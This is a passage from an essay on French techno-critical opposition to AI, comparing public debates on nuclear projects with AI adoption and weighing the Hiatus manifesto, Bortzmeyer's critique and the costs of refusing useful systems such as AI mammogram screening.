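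France built its reactors anyway, and the opposition became a permanent institution. *Le point de vue du Groupement de Scientifiques* (GSIEN, 2026) presents the views of a group of critical scientists, founded in 1975, on two nuclear projects in the Aube and Indre-et-Loire departments. The group wrote it for a public debate that ran from April to July 2026. French law provides for such debates on large projects while the developer can still change or drop them. The debate does not bind the developer, but it forces the developer to publish its plans and answer its critics, and it gives people outside the industry a reason to develop expertise. GSIEN alone has published more than 300 issues of its journal.

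Nothing comparable happens before a ministry introduces a chatbot. The comparison with nuclear power works best for data centres, which have an address, a grid connection and neighbours, so a public debate could examine them in a similar way. It works badly for software, because a reactor needs a licence and takes years to build, whereas a teacher can start using a chatbot immediately without asking anybody. A country that wanted to refuse chatbots as Austria refused the Zwentendorf nuclear plant would have to police what people do on their own computers, which few techno-critics would want.

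### Does the Hiatus appeal blame AI for too much?

Hiatus published its manifesto shortly before the Paris summit. Thomas Thibault signed it as president of Le Mouton Numérique. Régnauld is not among the individuals listed as first signatories.

Bortzmeyer, the network engineer who had reviewed Régnauld's 2020 book, generally agrees with the organisations behind the appeal and finds the official enthusiasm for AI delirious. However, Bortzmeyer (2025) argues in *Faut-il critiquer l'IA ?* that the appeal gives AI too large a role. Hiatus complains that organisations impose AI without considering its effects on human rights, but he sees the same fault in all digital technology and in all innovation. Hiatus also links AI to austerity in public services, and he responds that governments were already damaging those services by moving them online. His example is ANEF, the website through which foreigners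 in France apply for residence permits, which the country's rights ombudsman has severely criticised. He adds that a reader of the appeal might think things were going more or less well until AI came along, which is what AI's promoters want people to believe.

He also doubts that "AI" refers to anything definite. He calls it mainly a marketing term, and in August 2025 he gave a talk titled *L'IA n'existe pas* ("AI does not exist").

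The point about ANEF is good, because if Hiatus got its way and the government removed every AI system from public services, an applicant locked out of the website would still be locked out. The charge that the manifesto treats AI as a complete break is less fair, because its opening lines place AI's promises within more than half a century of talk about computerisation. The signatories also decline to prejudge specific applications that might serve the public interest. But the rest of the text attributes a great deal to "AI" in general, from neo-colonial exploitation to managerial control, and it would be hard to say which systems are responsible for which harms.

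Very little of this applies to Régnauld. He too sees AI as a continuation of earlier computerisation, and his association shares Bortzmeyer's dislike of the blanket term. But the manifesto describes society as "sommée de s'adapter" (summoned to adapt), and Régnauld's book of the following year is called *La sommation technologique*. The shared language shows a common reading of the politics, though it does not mean he agrees with every item on the list.

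Bortzmeyer may also have gone too far in the other direction. In February 2025, he thought it far from obvious that recent progress fundamentally changed the questions people were asking about digital technology. Putting a form online changed how an applicant reached an official, but a system that can read the file, weigh it and draft the decision could replace the official's judgement. That raises questions about responsibility and appeal that the online form did not.

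### What refusal costs

Critics of AI tend to overlook what people lose when it isn't used. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, published by Hernström and colleagues in 2025, radiologists using AI to read mammograms found 29% more cancers than radiologists working without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Some of those extra cancers might never have caused harm, but others would have been found later and at a worse stage. A health service that refused such a system would delay those women's diagnoses without their ever knowing. This system is not generative AI, which is another reason to decide on particular uses instead of on "AI" as a whole. Generative AI also helps people. For example, it can describe a photograph or a letter to a blind person at once, so they don't have to wait for a sighted friend.

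Germany's nuclear phase-out shows a risk in following the anti-nuclear precedent. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated the cost to society at three to eight billion euros a year, mainly because air pollution shortened people's lives. Some of the people exposed to that pollution had not welcomed the closures.

Régnauld could accept all this and still keep his position. Patients are among the people affected, so they would have a say. A hospital could adopt the mammogram system and reject rostering software for its nurses without contradicting his view. Rejecting particular systems in this way would give up far fewer benefits than a general halt.

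The people who would gain from a technology are often few and scattered, so a citizens' panel may include none of them. France's Citizens' Climate Convention had 150 members. If a condition affects one person in a thousand, a randomly drawn panel of that size has about an 86% chance of including nobody who has it. The panel can invite such people to testify, but only if somebody knows they exist. When a treatment or tool hasn't been developed yet, even the patients may not know they have anything to lose.
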